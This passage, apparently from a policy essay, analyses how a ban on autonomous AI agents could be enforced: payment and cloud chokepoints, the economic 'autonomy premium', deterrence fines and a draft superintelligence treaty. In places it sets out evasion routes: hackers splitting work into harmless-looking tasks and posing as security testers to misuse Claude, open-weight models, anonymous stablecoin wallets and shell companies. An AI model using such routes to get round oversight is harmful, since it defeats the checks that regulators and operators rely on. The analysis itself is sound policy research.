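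McCoy and colleagues then checked where each seller's next payment went after an account fell out of use. The table combines their categories.

| Type of seller | Accounts | Same bank | New bank | No successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacies, after complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
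| Software, after complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints forced most pharmacies to change banks but did not make them more likely to stop selling. Software sellers did seem more likely to stop, although the 38 per cent figure represents only six accounts. Messages between the sellers also suggest that complaints had this effect. One network told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A forum member wrote that the trade was in decline, and a week later that every such network had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because it covered all the software networks and attacked each new account as soon as it appeared.

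The surviving sellers adapted. Some demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, but this also drove away real customers, and one advertiser reported that only about 10 per cent of orders went through. Two software networks stopped selling the complaining company's products, so it had no grounds for further complaints. Pharmacies increasingly disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries, with false labels on about 10 per cent of transactions in 2010 and close to 70 per cent in the last two months of the study. Banks willing to take high-risk customers could charge them 10 per cent or more of each sale, compared with under 2 per cent for an ordinary shop.

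Online poker changed in a similar way after Congress forbade companies in 2006 to process payments for unlawful internet gambling. Listed companies such as PartyGaming quickly left the American market, and other poker companies stayed and took over their customers. In 2011 prosecutors accused the largest of those that stayed of disguising payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls, and of investing in a struggling bank in return for processing their payments.

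### The firms an agent would depend on

Payment enforcement hurt spammers because few banks would serve them, replacing a lost bank took weeks, and anyone could expose the violation by placing an order. An autonomous agent would depend on several kinds of company, but none clearly meets all three conditions.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell about three-fifths of the world's cloud computing, so a regulator could watch most of the market through three companies. But thousands of smaller firms also rent out servers, and an agent that uses a model over the internet needs only a cheap, ordinary server, which its owner could replace in minutes. Cloud providers know who pays and how much computing power each customer uses, but they can't tell from this whether a program is a lawful service or an agent. They could learn more by inspecting customers' software, but many promise not to, and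 some sell hardware that encrypts data so that the provider can't read it.

American cloud rules have so far concerned who customers are and where they come from. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposed reporting requirement rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later. The ownership checks in the November 2026 rule on chip rental also concern where customers are based. No American rule appears to require a provider to find out whether a customer is running an autonomous agent.

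Companies that run their own models are better placed to notice a banned agent, because they receive every request it sends. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the victims, but the hackers had already broken into a few of their targets. They had divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretended to be testing the organisations' security. The owner of a banned agent could do the same, or switch to an open-weight model, whose developer wouldn't receive the agent's requests. Developers, like banks, would also lose revenue by refusing customers.

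An agent that bought from ordinary shops could not easily do without Visa and Mastercard. But a purchase it makes with its owner's card looks much like a purchase by the owner. New payment systems could help tell the two apart. In 2025 both networks announced ways for AI programs to identify themselves to shops. That September Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a customer signs a digital "mandate" stating what a program may buy and on what terms.

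These systems exist to make automated shopping easier, but regulators could adapt them. Regulators could, for example, permit a mandate to buy one train ticket for under $100 and forbid a mandate to spend $100,000 on whatever makes a profit. Lawful companies would probably comply, but someone running an illegal agent would leave out the label and let the agent pay as if it were a person.

Identity services, which confirm that a new account belongs to a real person, could make it harder for agents to open accounts. But an agent's owner can use a real identity, or pay someone else for theirs, as money launderers do when they recruit people to open bank accounts. Weak checks provide almost no protection. Researchers working with Twitter once bought about 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers for around $5,000, or about 4 cents each. They used these to build a program that detected millions more.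 Immediately after Twitter suspended the detected accounts, 90 per cent of the researchers' new purchases were already useless, but two weeks later only 50 per cent were.

### Payments without a bank

An agent could avoid banks and card networks by using stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them equal in value to a currency, usually the dollar. A person or program can create a stablecoin wallet without giving a name. In 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, a system that lets a program pay a website in stablecoins for data or computing power without opening an account there. The seller may know only the buyer's wallet address.

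Criminals already prefer stablecoins to other cryptocurrencies because stablecoins hold a steady value. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that stablecoins made up 63 per cent of illicit cryptocurrency transactions by value in 2024 and 84 per cent in 2025.

The issuer of a stablecoin can help enforce a ban by freezing the tokens in a particular wallet. Tether, the largest issuer, often does so when police ask. The GENIUS Act, an American law of July 2025, requires issuers to follow anti-money-laundering rules and be able to freeze tokens. It takes effect no later than January 2027. However, issuers see only wallets and amounts, so someone else has to tell them which wallet belongs to an illegal agent. By then the agent may have exchanged its tokens for bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it.

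Some issuers are also beyond the reach of American law. In early 2025 a company in Kyrgyzstan launched A7A5, a stablecoin backed by Russian roubles. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on businesses behind it that August, yet Chainalysis estimates that more than $90 billion moved through A7A5 in less than a year.

The counterfeiters whom McCoy and colleagues studied tried Bitcoin after losing their banks, but it failed because their customers were ordinary shoppers who wanted to pay by card. An agent that traded with businesses already using stablecoins would not have this problem. A government could still put pressure on the companies that sell to agents, for example by requiring data centres to identify every customer who pays in stablecoins. An agent with plenty of anonymous money would then find it harder to rent the computers it needed.

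## How much more is an autonomous agent worth than a permitted AI service?

The owner of an illegal agent would have to hide it from banks, cloud providers and inspectors. Hiding it is worth the trouble only if the agent earns more than the owner could earn lawfully, including by using permitted AI services. The incentive to evade the ban is therefore the autonomy premium, the extra value of an autonomous agent over the best permitted AI service for the same work. This premium could be small even if AI as a whole were worth trillions of dollars.

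### A task worth $100

Suppose a firm earns $100 each time it checks a company's invoices against its contracts. A permitted service does this with $5 of computing, and an employee then spends half an hour reviewing the result, which costs $25. An agent also uses $5 of computing, but nobody reviews its work. It makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100, and each mistake costs the firm $500, so mistakes cost $5 a task on average. Assume for simplicity that the employee catches every mistake the service makes.

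| Per task | AI service | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $100 | $100 |
| Computing | $5 | $5 |
| Human review | $25 | $0 |
| Expected errors | $0 | $5 |
| Gain | $70 | $90 |

The agent is worth $90 a task to the firm and the permitted service is worth $70, so the premium is $20. A firm that performs 500,000 of these tasks a year would make an extra $10 million by using the agent illegally. Comparing the agent with no AI at all would give $45 million, which greatly overstates the incentive to break the ban.

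Competition affects who receives the $20. If most firms obey the ban, they will bid the price down towards $30, the cost of doing the task lawfully. A firm that secretly uses an agent can charge the same $30 and keep the $20. If every firm cheated, the price would fall towards $10 and the savings would go to customers. A firm therefore profits most from cheating when nearly all the others comply.

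Agents could also do work that is not worth doing with a service. The firm would not pay $30 for a service to do a task worth $20, but an agent could do it for $10. If the firm found another 500,000 such tasks a year, with values spread evenly between $10 and $30, it would gain an average of $10 on each, or $5 million a year.

The firm in this example pays for all its agent's mistakes. If customers or strangers paid half the cost, the firm's own premium would rise to $22.50 a task, but society would gain no more than before.

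### Drexler and Branwen

Drexler calls the practical incentives to develop AGI agents "surprisingly weak". People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and care about the quality, reliability and cost of the result. He expects curiosity and old ambitions to lead some people to build self-directed, human-like agents, but he thinks military and economic competition do not in themselves require them.

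He also argues that anyone who expects an agent to do more than comprehensive services has either misunderstood his model or rejected it, because those services include coordinating other services. This makes his claim true almost by definition, since agents add nothing if services can do everything useful. A business would still want to know whether the services it can actually buy are as cheap and fast as an agent.

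The essayist Gwern Branwen takes the opposite view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen's "tool AIs" only give information, and people approve and carry out every action. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why this becomes a handicap. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the slowest remaining step determines the total time.

Suppose a program spends nine hours on a job and a person then takes one hour to review it. Removing the reviewer would save 10 per cent of the time. If a better program does its part in 54 minutes, the whole job takes 1 hour 54 minutes, and removing the reviewer would save more than half. But the reviewer still costs the same. Faster programs raise the premium only if delay is expensive or if the firm takes on so many more jobs that it has to hire more reviewers.

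Human review can also lose its value. Branwen describes contests in which people and chess programs played as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were losing more often because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A chess game has a clear winner, though, and a business reviewer may have information about the customer or the law that the program lacks.

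Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always imitate a tool by taking no outside action, so it should do at least as well, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help. Systems also learn more efficiently if they can choose which data to study and how long to compute. But most of Branwen's examples are choices inside a computation or a training run. Attention mechanisms, for example, let a model give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Translation services already use these mechanisms, and a ban on autonomous agents would not need to restrict them.

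Drexler and Branwen disagree less than they seem to, because they define agents differently. Drexler doubts the value of open-ended agents that modify themselves, while Branwen counts any system that acts without human approval as an agent. Drexler would therefore class a program that completes a bounded job with nobody checking the result as a service, and Branwen would class it as an agent. High-frequency trading, one of Branwen's main examples, uses such programs because no person could approve trades that take a fraction of a second. Removing people from bounded jobs could therefore be very valuable even if giving a system open-ended goals adds little.

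In the invoice example, the service costs $30 only because a person checks every result. If the law let the service run unchecked, it would cost $10, the same as the agent, and the premium would disappear. The value of autonomy under a ban depends partly on how much human checking the law requires for services.

Branwen concedes that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but believes "the pressure will always be there". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories are trying to build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense. That is evidence of demand for agents, but not of how much more users would pay for one than for a supervised service.

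### How one company dealt with review

The best recent evidence on the cost of human review comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was accepted pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

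Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, relative to colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

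The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also reviewed less thoroughly, leaving written comments on about 21 per cent of pull requests, down from 39 per cent.

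These results support Branwen's claim that people become the bottleneck and that companies then bypass them. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to acceptance. But the company dealt with the bottleneck largely by using AI to review code, which is a bounded task and the kind of cross-checking Drexler recommends. Better services can therefore reduce the premium by making review cheaper.

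It is less clear whether the missing human reviews mattered. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss security holes, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company may also have labelled mainly its safer changes as AI-written. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They regard the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry because the company had generous AI budgets and much new code.

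### More code, few extra products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) come closest to comparing supervised with autonomous systems. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how many commits (saved sets of changes) each made.

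Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a developer types, raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that complete assigned tasks on their own brought it to 180 per cent. The more independent agents therefore raised commits from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original level, an increase of about 17 per cent.

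That 17 per cent is the closest thing to a measured autonomy premium, but it has serious limits. Developers chose their own tools, and those who adopted the newest ones may have differed in other ways. Commits have no fixed monetary value. The agents also worked on bounded tasks, and a person had to review their work before merging it, so many of these agents would probably remain legal under a ban.

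Most of the extra code did not lead to new products. Releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only about 30 per cent. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most independent agents, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30 per cent figure comes from the other two kinds of tool.

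With those two kinds of tool, commits rose by 140 per cent and releases by about 30 per cent. If the same relationship held for the further 17 per cent increase in commits, releases would rise by roughly another 5 to 7 per cent, depending on how one extends the trend. For a firm that spends $20 million a year on developers, 5 to 7 per cent more output for the same money would be worth $1 million to $1.4 million a year. The firm would gain nothing if people could not test and release the extra software.

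Demirer and colleagues explain the lost output by how poorly AI work substitutes for human work at later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. If the two inputs have equal weight, output at one stage is

Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of AI-written code and H is the human effort spent on reviewing and finishing it. Both start at 1. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption. If X doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. Even with unlimited X, output rises by only 26 per cent. If both double, output doubles.

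These figures can support either side of the dispute. AI's modest effect on finished software suggests that the immediate temptation to break a ban would also be modest. But if people are the bottleneck, a future agent that could also do their part of the work would be worth far more than supervised AI that only writes code faster.

Some bottlenecks would remain even without human reviewers. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the main app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them. An agent that produced even more apps would solve neither problem unless it was also better at judging what people want.

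### What businesses report

Business surveys show growing use of agents but no matching growth in profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Forty per cent of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue said their company was scaling up its use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at about 22 per cent.

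Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 per cent said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. These answers are opinions, and executives may find it hard to separate AI's effect on profits from other influences. AI can also create value without raising profits, because competition can force firms to pass the savings on to customers.

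About 6 per cent of respondents attributed at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. In most business functions, their organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling up agents. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check the results, and nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. The survey can't show whether agents caused the profits or whether well-run companies are more likely to adopt all of these practices.

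McKinsey's definition of an agent is also much broader than a ban's would be. It covers any system that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps in a workflow by itself. A program that handles a customer's refund would qualify, though a ban would probably permit it.

### How reliable an unsupervised agent must be

In the invoice example, skipping the review saves $25 per task and each unnoticed mistake costs $500, so an agent is worth more than the service only if it makes mistakes in fewer than one task in 20. If a mistake cost $5,000, the threshold would be one task in 200.

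METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The estimates come from more than a hundred software tasks. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the newer Claude Opus 4.5, though it later corrected a fault that had raised recent estimates by up to about a fifth. By May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that the test tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that.

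Longer horizons make agents useful for more work, but a 50 per cent success rate is far too low for the invoice firm. METR also publishes shorter horizons for 80 per cent success, but on tasks of that length an agent would still fail four times as often as the firm could tolerate. Unsupervised agents therefore make sense first for tasks much shorter than the published horizons, or where failure is obvious and cheap. If a program crashes during testing, for example, the developer can spend another $5 on computing and try again, but a subtle error in a contract may go unnoticed until it causes a lawsuit.

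### Four ways to estimate the premium

Developers' revenue is the easiest figure to find. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Annualised revenue projects a short period's sales over a full year. Larger, more recent figures come from unnamed sources. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion.

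Revenue on this scale shows strong demand for AI, but it covers chatbots, coding tools and agents together. Suppose a developer with $70 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it from autonomous agents, and customers would have paid three-quarters as much for a supervised version. The premium for autonomy would be only $3.5 billion. That figure could understate what autonomy is worth, because some customers gain much more from a product than they pay for it.

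Another method adds up the wages of people whose work AI could do. This measures the premium only if it is limited to people who are still needed when the lawful service is used. In the invoice example, review takes 250,000 hours a year and costs $12.5 million. The agent saves this money, but its mistakes cost $2.5 million, so the premium is $10 million. Counting the wages of everyone who checked invoices before AI arrived would include savings that the lawful service already provides.

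Wage estimates also assume that companies will replace people as soon as they can. In the McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent said it had.

Task-based growth models estimate effects on a whole economy. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work. Acemoglu estimated that within ten years companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6 per cent of tasks in the United States, weighted by economic importance, and that this would cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4 per cent. Productivity would then rise by a total of about 0.66 per cent over the decade (0.046 × 0.144).

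The same method can estimate the premium by counting only the extra saving from autonomy. If agents saved another 5 per cent of the cost of the same tasks, the gain would be 0.23 per cent, or about $69 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Both of Acemoglu's inputs could be too low because they draw on studies of early AI tools, and the method leaves out new products and faster scientific research.

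High-growth models assume that AI can eventually do nearly all work. Companies could then expand production by building more computers, without waiting for more workers to grow up and train, and reinvest the proceeds in still more. In a 2023 paper, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found it plausible that this would speed up economic growth about tenfold, but warned against high confidence. Korinek and Suh, cited by Demirer and colleagues, model how inputs in fixed supply could still hold growth back.

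If human approval were one of those scarce inputs, the autonomy premium could eventually make up most of AI's value. In the formula for software output, unlimited AI work raised output by only 26 per cent when human effort stayed fixed. But if services could work safely with occasional human guidance, as Drexler expects, they would allow much of the same growth, and the premium would be far smaller. The low and high estimates therefore differ partly because of assumptions about how much work AI can do, and partly because of assumptions about how much human attention each piece of work needs.

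Researchers could measure the premium more directly by giving the same AI model many real tasks, randomly assigning human review to half of them, and comparing the value of the results after subtracting the costs of computing, review and mistakes. No published study appears to have done this for long, open-ended work. He and colleagues cite trials in which AI made programmers from 19 per cent slower to more than 50 per cent faster, but these compared people with and without AI.

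Even a good experiment could miss rare disasters. Suppose an unsupervised agent causes $1 million of damage once in every 10,000 tasks, and a human reviewer would prevent it. The damage adds $100 to the expected cost of each task, far more than the $20 premium. Yet a trial of 500 unsupervised tasks would have a 95 per cent chance of including no such disaster, and the researchers would probably report that the agent saved money. A business might make the same mistake, or might not care if other people would bear the damage.

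### Who would gain most

The premium is largest where review makes up much of the cost, mistakes cost the owner little money, and the work comes in large volumes. Fraud is one example. Suppose an agent can hold a conversation with a potential victim for 5 cents and steals an average of 20 cents per conversation. Paying someone 50 cents to supervise each conversation would make the fraud unprofitable. Without supervision, 10 million conversations would earn $1.5 million. Most failed attempts would cost the fraudster almost nothing. Lawful AI services would also try to refuse the work.

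Hospitals and law firms would usually gain less from skipping review, because a single mistake can cost more than many hours of checking. They also need someone to take responsibility for the result. They might still want agents for scheduling or research, where a person can correct errors before they do harm.

Software companies with new products may have more to gain than those that maintain old ones. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44 per cent in code repositories started since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12 per cent and not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. Managers increased their output by 86 per cent, more than any other group, probably because many had written little code before. These figures measure the value of AI as a whole,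 but they suggest where agents could work with the least help.

Armed forces may value speed more than savings. If an enemy's system reacts in seconds, a system that waits a minute for approval may be useless. The premium is then the whole military value of acting in time, which nobody can calculate from wages. Branwen notes that the US Air Force struggled to find enough people to oversee its drones, and cites signs that those it had were starting to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. Still, a missile-defence system that reacts within seconds has a limited task, so a government could use one without building an agent that pursues broad goals.

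### How the premium changes as AI improves

Better AI models can make both the service and the agent cheaper. The effect on the premium depends on which one needs less human work or makes fewer mistakes. The table shows the invoice example with one or two assumptions changed at a time.

| Change | Service cost | Agent cost | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| Human review falls to $10 | $15 | $10 | $5 |
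| Agent's expected errors fall to $1 | $30 | $6 | $24 |
| Both improvements | $15 | $6 | $9 |
| Law requires a second reviewer | $55 | $10 | $45 |
| Law permits an unchecked service | $10 | $10 | $0 |

A perfect agent would raise the premium for this task by only $5, because the most it could save is the $25 cost of review. Cheaper review can lower the premium by much more than $5. It makes the permitted service a better substitute, which weakens the incentive to break the law, as the refrigerants that replaced CFCs did.

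Technical progress will often benefit both banned agents and permitted services. A model that makes fewer mistakes lets an agent work alone more safely, but it could also let a lawful provider check one result in ten instead of every one. If lawmakers still require a human to check every result, the savings from better models will go mainly to people who break the ban. If they allow lighter checks, lawful firms will share the savings, but some of their services will run with so little supervision that inspectors may find them hard to tell from agents.

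The table covers only work that a service can also do. Some projects, such as running a small company for a year, may be hard to divide into bounded tasks because each decision depends on how the last one turned out. A manager could still use services for every step, but would have to follow the whole project closely enough to choose the next step. If that takes 500 hours at $100 an hour, an agent that managed equally well would save $50,000 per company. An owner with a thousand such companies would save $50 million a year, even if the services were almost free.

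## How large would the enforcement burden of a ban on agents be?

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker modelled offenders as weighing expected gains against expected losses. A simple version of his model shows how large the penalties would have to be to deter people from running an agent, and how much this depends on the chance of catching violators.

### A fine large enough to deter

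Let V be the autonomy premium, C the cost of hiding the agent, p the detection probability and F the penalty. A violator who escapes keeps V. One whom the authorities catch loses V and pays F. Both have to pay C, so running the agent is worthwhile if

(1 − p)V − C − pF > 0

Suppose V is $10 million, C is $1 million and p is one in four. The owner has a three-in-four chance of keeping $10 million, which is worth $7.5 million, and spends $1 million on hiding. That leaves an expected gain of $6.5 million. Because the owner pays the fine only one time in four, the fine has to be four times the expected gain, or $26 million, to cancel it.

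The table shows the smallest fine that deters the owner when hiding costs $1 million.

| Detection probability | Premium of $10 million | Premium of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0 | $10 million |
| 50% | $8 million | $98 million |
| 25% | $26 million | $296 million |
| 10% | $80 million | $890 million |
| 1% | $890 million | $9.8 billion |

These figures assume that a violator who gets caught loses the whole gain. If the authorities cannot recover the $10 million the agent has already earned, the fine at a 25 per cent chance of detection rises from $26 million to $36 million.

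A government can also deter violators without raising the fine. At the same detection probability, every extra $1 million the owner must spend on hiding reduces the necessary fine by $4 million. Better AI services help almost as much, since every $1 million they take off the premium reduces the necessary fine by $3 million. If the premium is below about $1.3 million, the cost of hiding alone deters the owner and the government needs no fine.

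Raising the fine looks like the cheapest method, because a legislature can increase it at almost no cost. Some regulators already impose large fines. Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security reached a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over illegal shipments of chipmaking equipment. The bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

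Very large fines are risky for honest firms when the law is vague. If a lawful provider has a 1 per cent chance that a court will wrongly classify its service as an agent, a $296 million fine costs it about $3 million on average. Many providers would withdraw a service that earned less than that.

The alternative is to catch more violators, which requires inspectors and investigations. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury 2019) explains Becker's conclusion that society's total loss is smallest when some crime remains, because enforcement is costly. But if a single agent could cause a catastrophe, the government might have to keep spending long after finding each additional violator had become very expensive.

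### Violators who cannot pay

A fine of $26 million will not deter a company that owns $5 million, since it can lose only what it has. If A is the most that a violator can lose, the authorities need a detection probability of at least

p = (V − C)/(V + A)

With a premium of $10 million, hiding costs of $1 million and assets of $5 million, this comes to 60 per cent, rising to 94 per cent if the premium is $100 million. The owner could also run the agent through a shell company with no assets, and would then have only the profit to lose.

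The usual solution is to threaten offenders with prison. Suppose the owner of the $5 million company would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison. A 20-year sentence, the maximum that Sanders and Casar propose for building superintelligence, would raise the possible loss to $25 million and lower the necessary detection probability from 60 to about 26 per cent. The probability would fall less if owners, like drug dealers, gave too little weight to distant punishment.

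Prison is also expensive for the state. The White House's *National Drug Control Budget* (2025) requested $4.1 billion for federal prisons and $3.1 billion for the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A government could reduce the need for prison by requiring anyone who rents a lot of computing power to carry insurance or deposit money in advance. The authorities would then have money to collect after a violation, though small lawful firms would also have to pay for the insurance or deposit.

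### Violators that are states

No court can jail a government and few can make one pay a fine, so the penalty for a state is whatever other states are willing to impose, such as sanctions, lost trade or a military attack. If a government expects a secret agent programme to bring it $50 billion in military and economic advantage, and has an even chance of getting caught before it benefits, the penalty must cost it about $50 billion to deter it. Sanctions of that size would also hurt the countries that impose them.

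A state can also refuse to let inspectors in. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In March 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2026), which inspects nuclear facilities, told its board that it had not had access to Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for more than eight months and could no longer assure that Iran had not diverted them. In a later statement, the IAEA (2026) reported that it had stopped all inspections on the ground in Iran that February. Copies of an AI model would be much harder to account for than this uranium, which was physical, already recorded by the agency, and held in a country that other governments knew to watch.

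### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for enforcing a related ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that would ban AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, along with work that brings such a system closer, but would not ban autonomous agents as such.

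The draft relies mainly on controlling chips. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Developers could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ operations.

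The limits on chips and training reinforce each other. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A person with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a minor model without permission but would struggle to train a powerful one.

Smaller clusters would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult. Their plan is to monitor the largest clusters on the first day, those above 1,000 chips by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. It allows two years to find the rest, although the treaty text requires countries to register every covered cluster within 120 days.

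If a country suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours of approval. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. In a country with 2,000 suspicious sites, inspectors choosing at random would reach at most 1 per cent of them each year. Tips from informants and intelligence agencies should help inspectors choose much better than that, and the draft offers informants asylum and protection from retaliation.

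A bigger weakness is that every challenge inspection needs the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Monitoring at declared facilities would continue without a vote, and Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well.

Penalties would start with measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The council would review the attack, and other members would agree not to retaliate if it met the treaty's conditions. Countries outside the treaty would not have made that promise, so attacking one could start a war. According to MIRI's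 *Summary*, a member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time the others could try to remove its ability to build superintelligence.

The draft would leave most of the problem of autonomous agents unsolved. It would let people keep running existing models, partly because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop the use of models whose weights are already public. Someone with sixteen H100s could run a large agent without declaring the hardware, since the chips have enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model.

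Scher and colleagues concede that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking what an existing one is doing. They accept this because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much by themselves. Developers have since released far more capable models. A ban on agents would need monitoring that the draft largely avoids, because inspectors would have to examine what programs do as well as where the chips are.

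More people could also break a ban on agents. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Running an agent on a published model takes much less skill than these researchers' work. Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, had 8 million users in April 2025.

### What enforcement agencies cost

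Executive Council members would pay for the treaty's inspectors, but the draft gives no amount. The budgets of existing agencies give a rough idea of the scale. The figures below come from Kessler, the White House, the Justice Department, Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* and the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*.

| Agency or activity | Year | Budget | Posts |
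|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control enforcement | 2026 | $122 million | 299 |
| The same, requested | 2027 | $301 million | 669 |
| Whole US export-control bureau | 2026 | $235 million | – |
| US Drug Enforcement Administration, requested | 2027 | $2.9 billion | 7,723 |
| US drug interdiction, all federal agencies, requested | 2026 | $6.9 billion | – |
| IAEA regular budget, all work | 2026 | €442 million | – |

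The DEA's budget request is about 24 times what the United States spends on export-control enforcement, yet drugs remain widely available. The IAEA's budget pays for inspections and other work, such as nuclear safety and technical aid. Its inspection task is easier in one respect than enforcing a ban on agents would be, because most countries have few nuclear facilities but many computers.

Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He was asking for money, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 but that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

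Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2027 budget request includes nearly $152 million for 290 enforcement agents and 23 support staff, or about $485,000 per post. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said fines would cover the cost of the agents. The bureau's 2025 penalties would have covered its whole requested enforcement budget, but a ban that deterred most violators would bring in much less.

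The same cost per post gives a rough estimate of what a national inspectorate would cost. Suppose 100,000 organisations in a country could run a profitable agent, each inspector can examine 20 of them a year, and an inspection has a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden agent if there is one. To have a 25 per cent chance of detecting any given hidden agent in a year, the government must inspect 50,000 organisations. That would take 2,500 inspectors and cost about $1.2 billion, which is ten times what the United States now spends on export-control enforcement but less than half the DEA's request.

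Doubling the detection probability to 50 per cent would cost $2.4 billion and require inspecting every organisation every year. If cheaper hardware let a million organisations run agents, even the 25 per cent target would cost about $12 billion.

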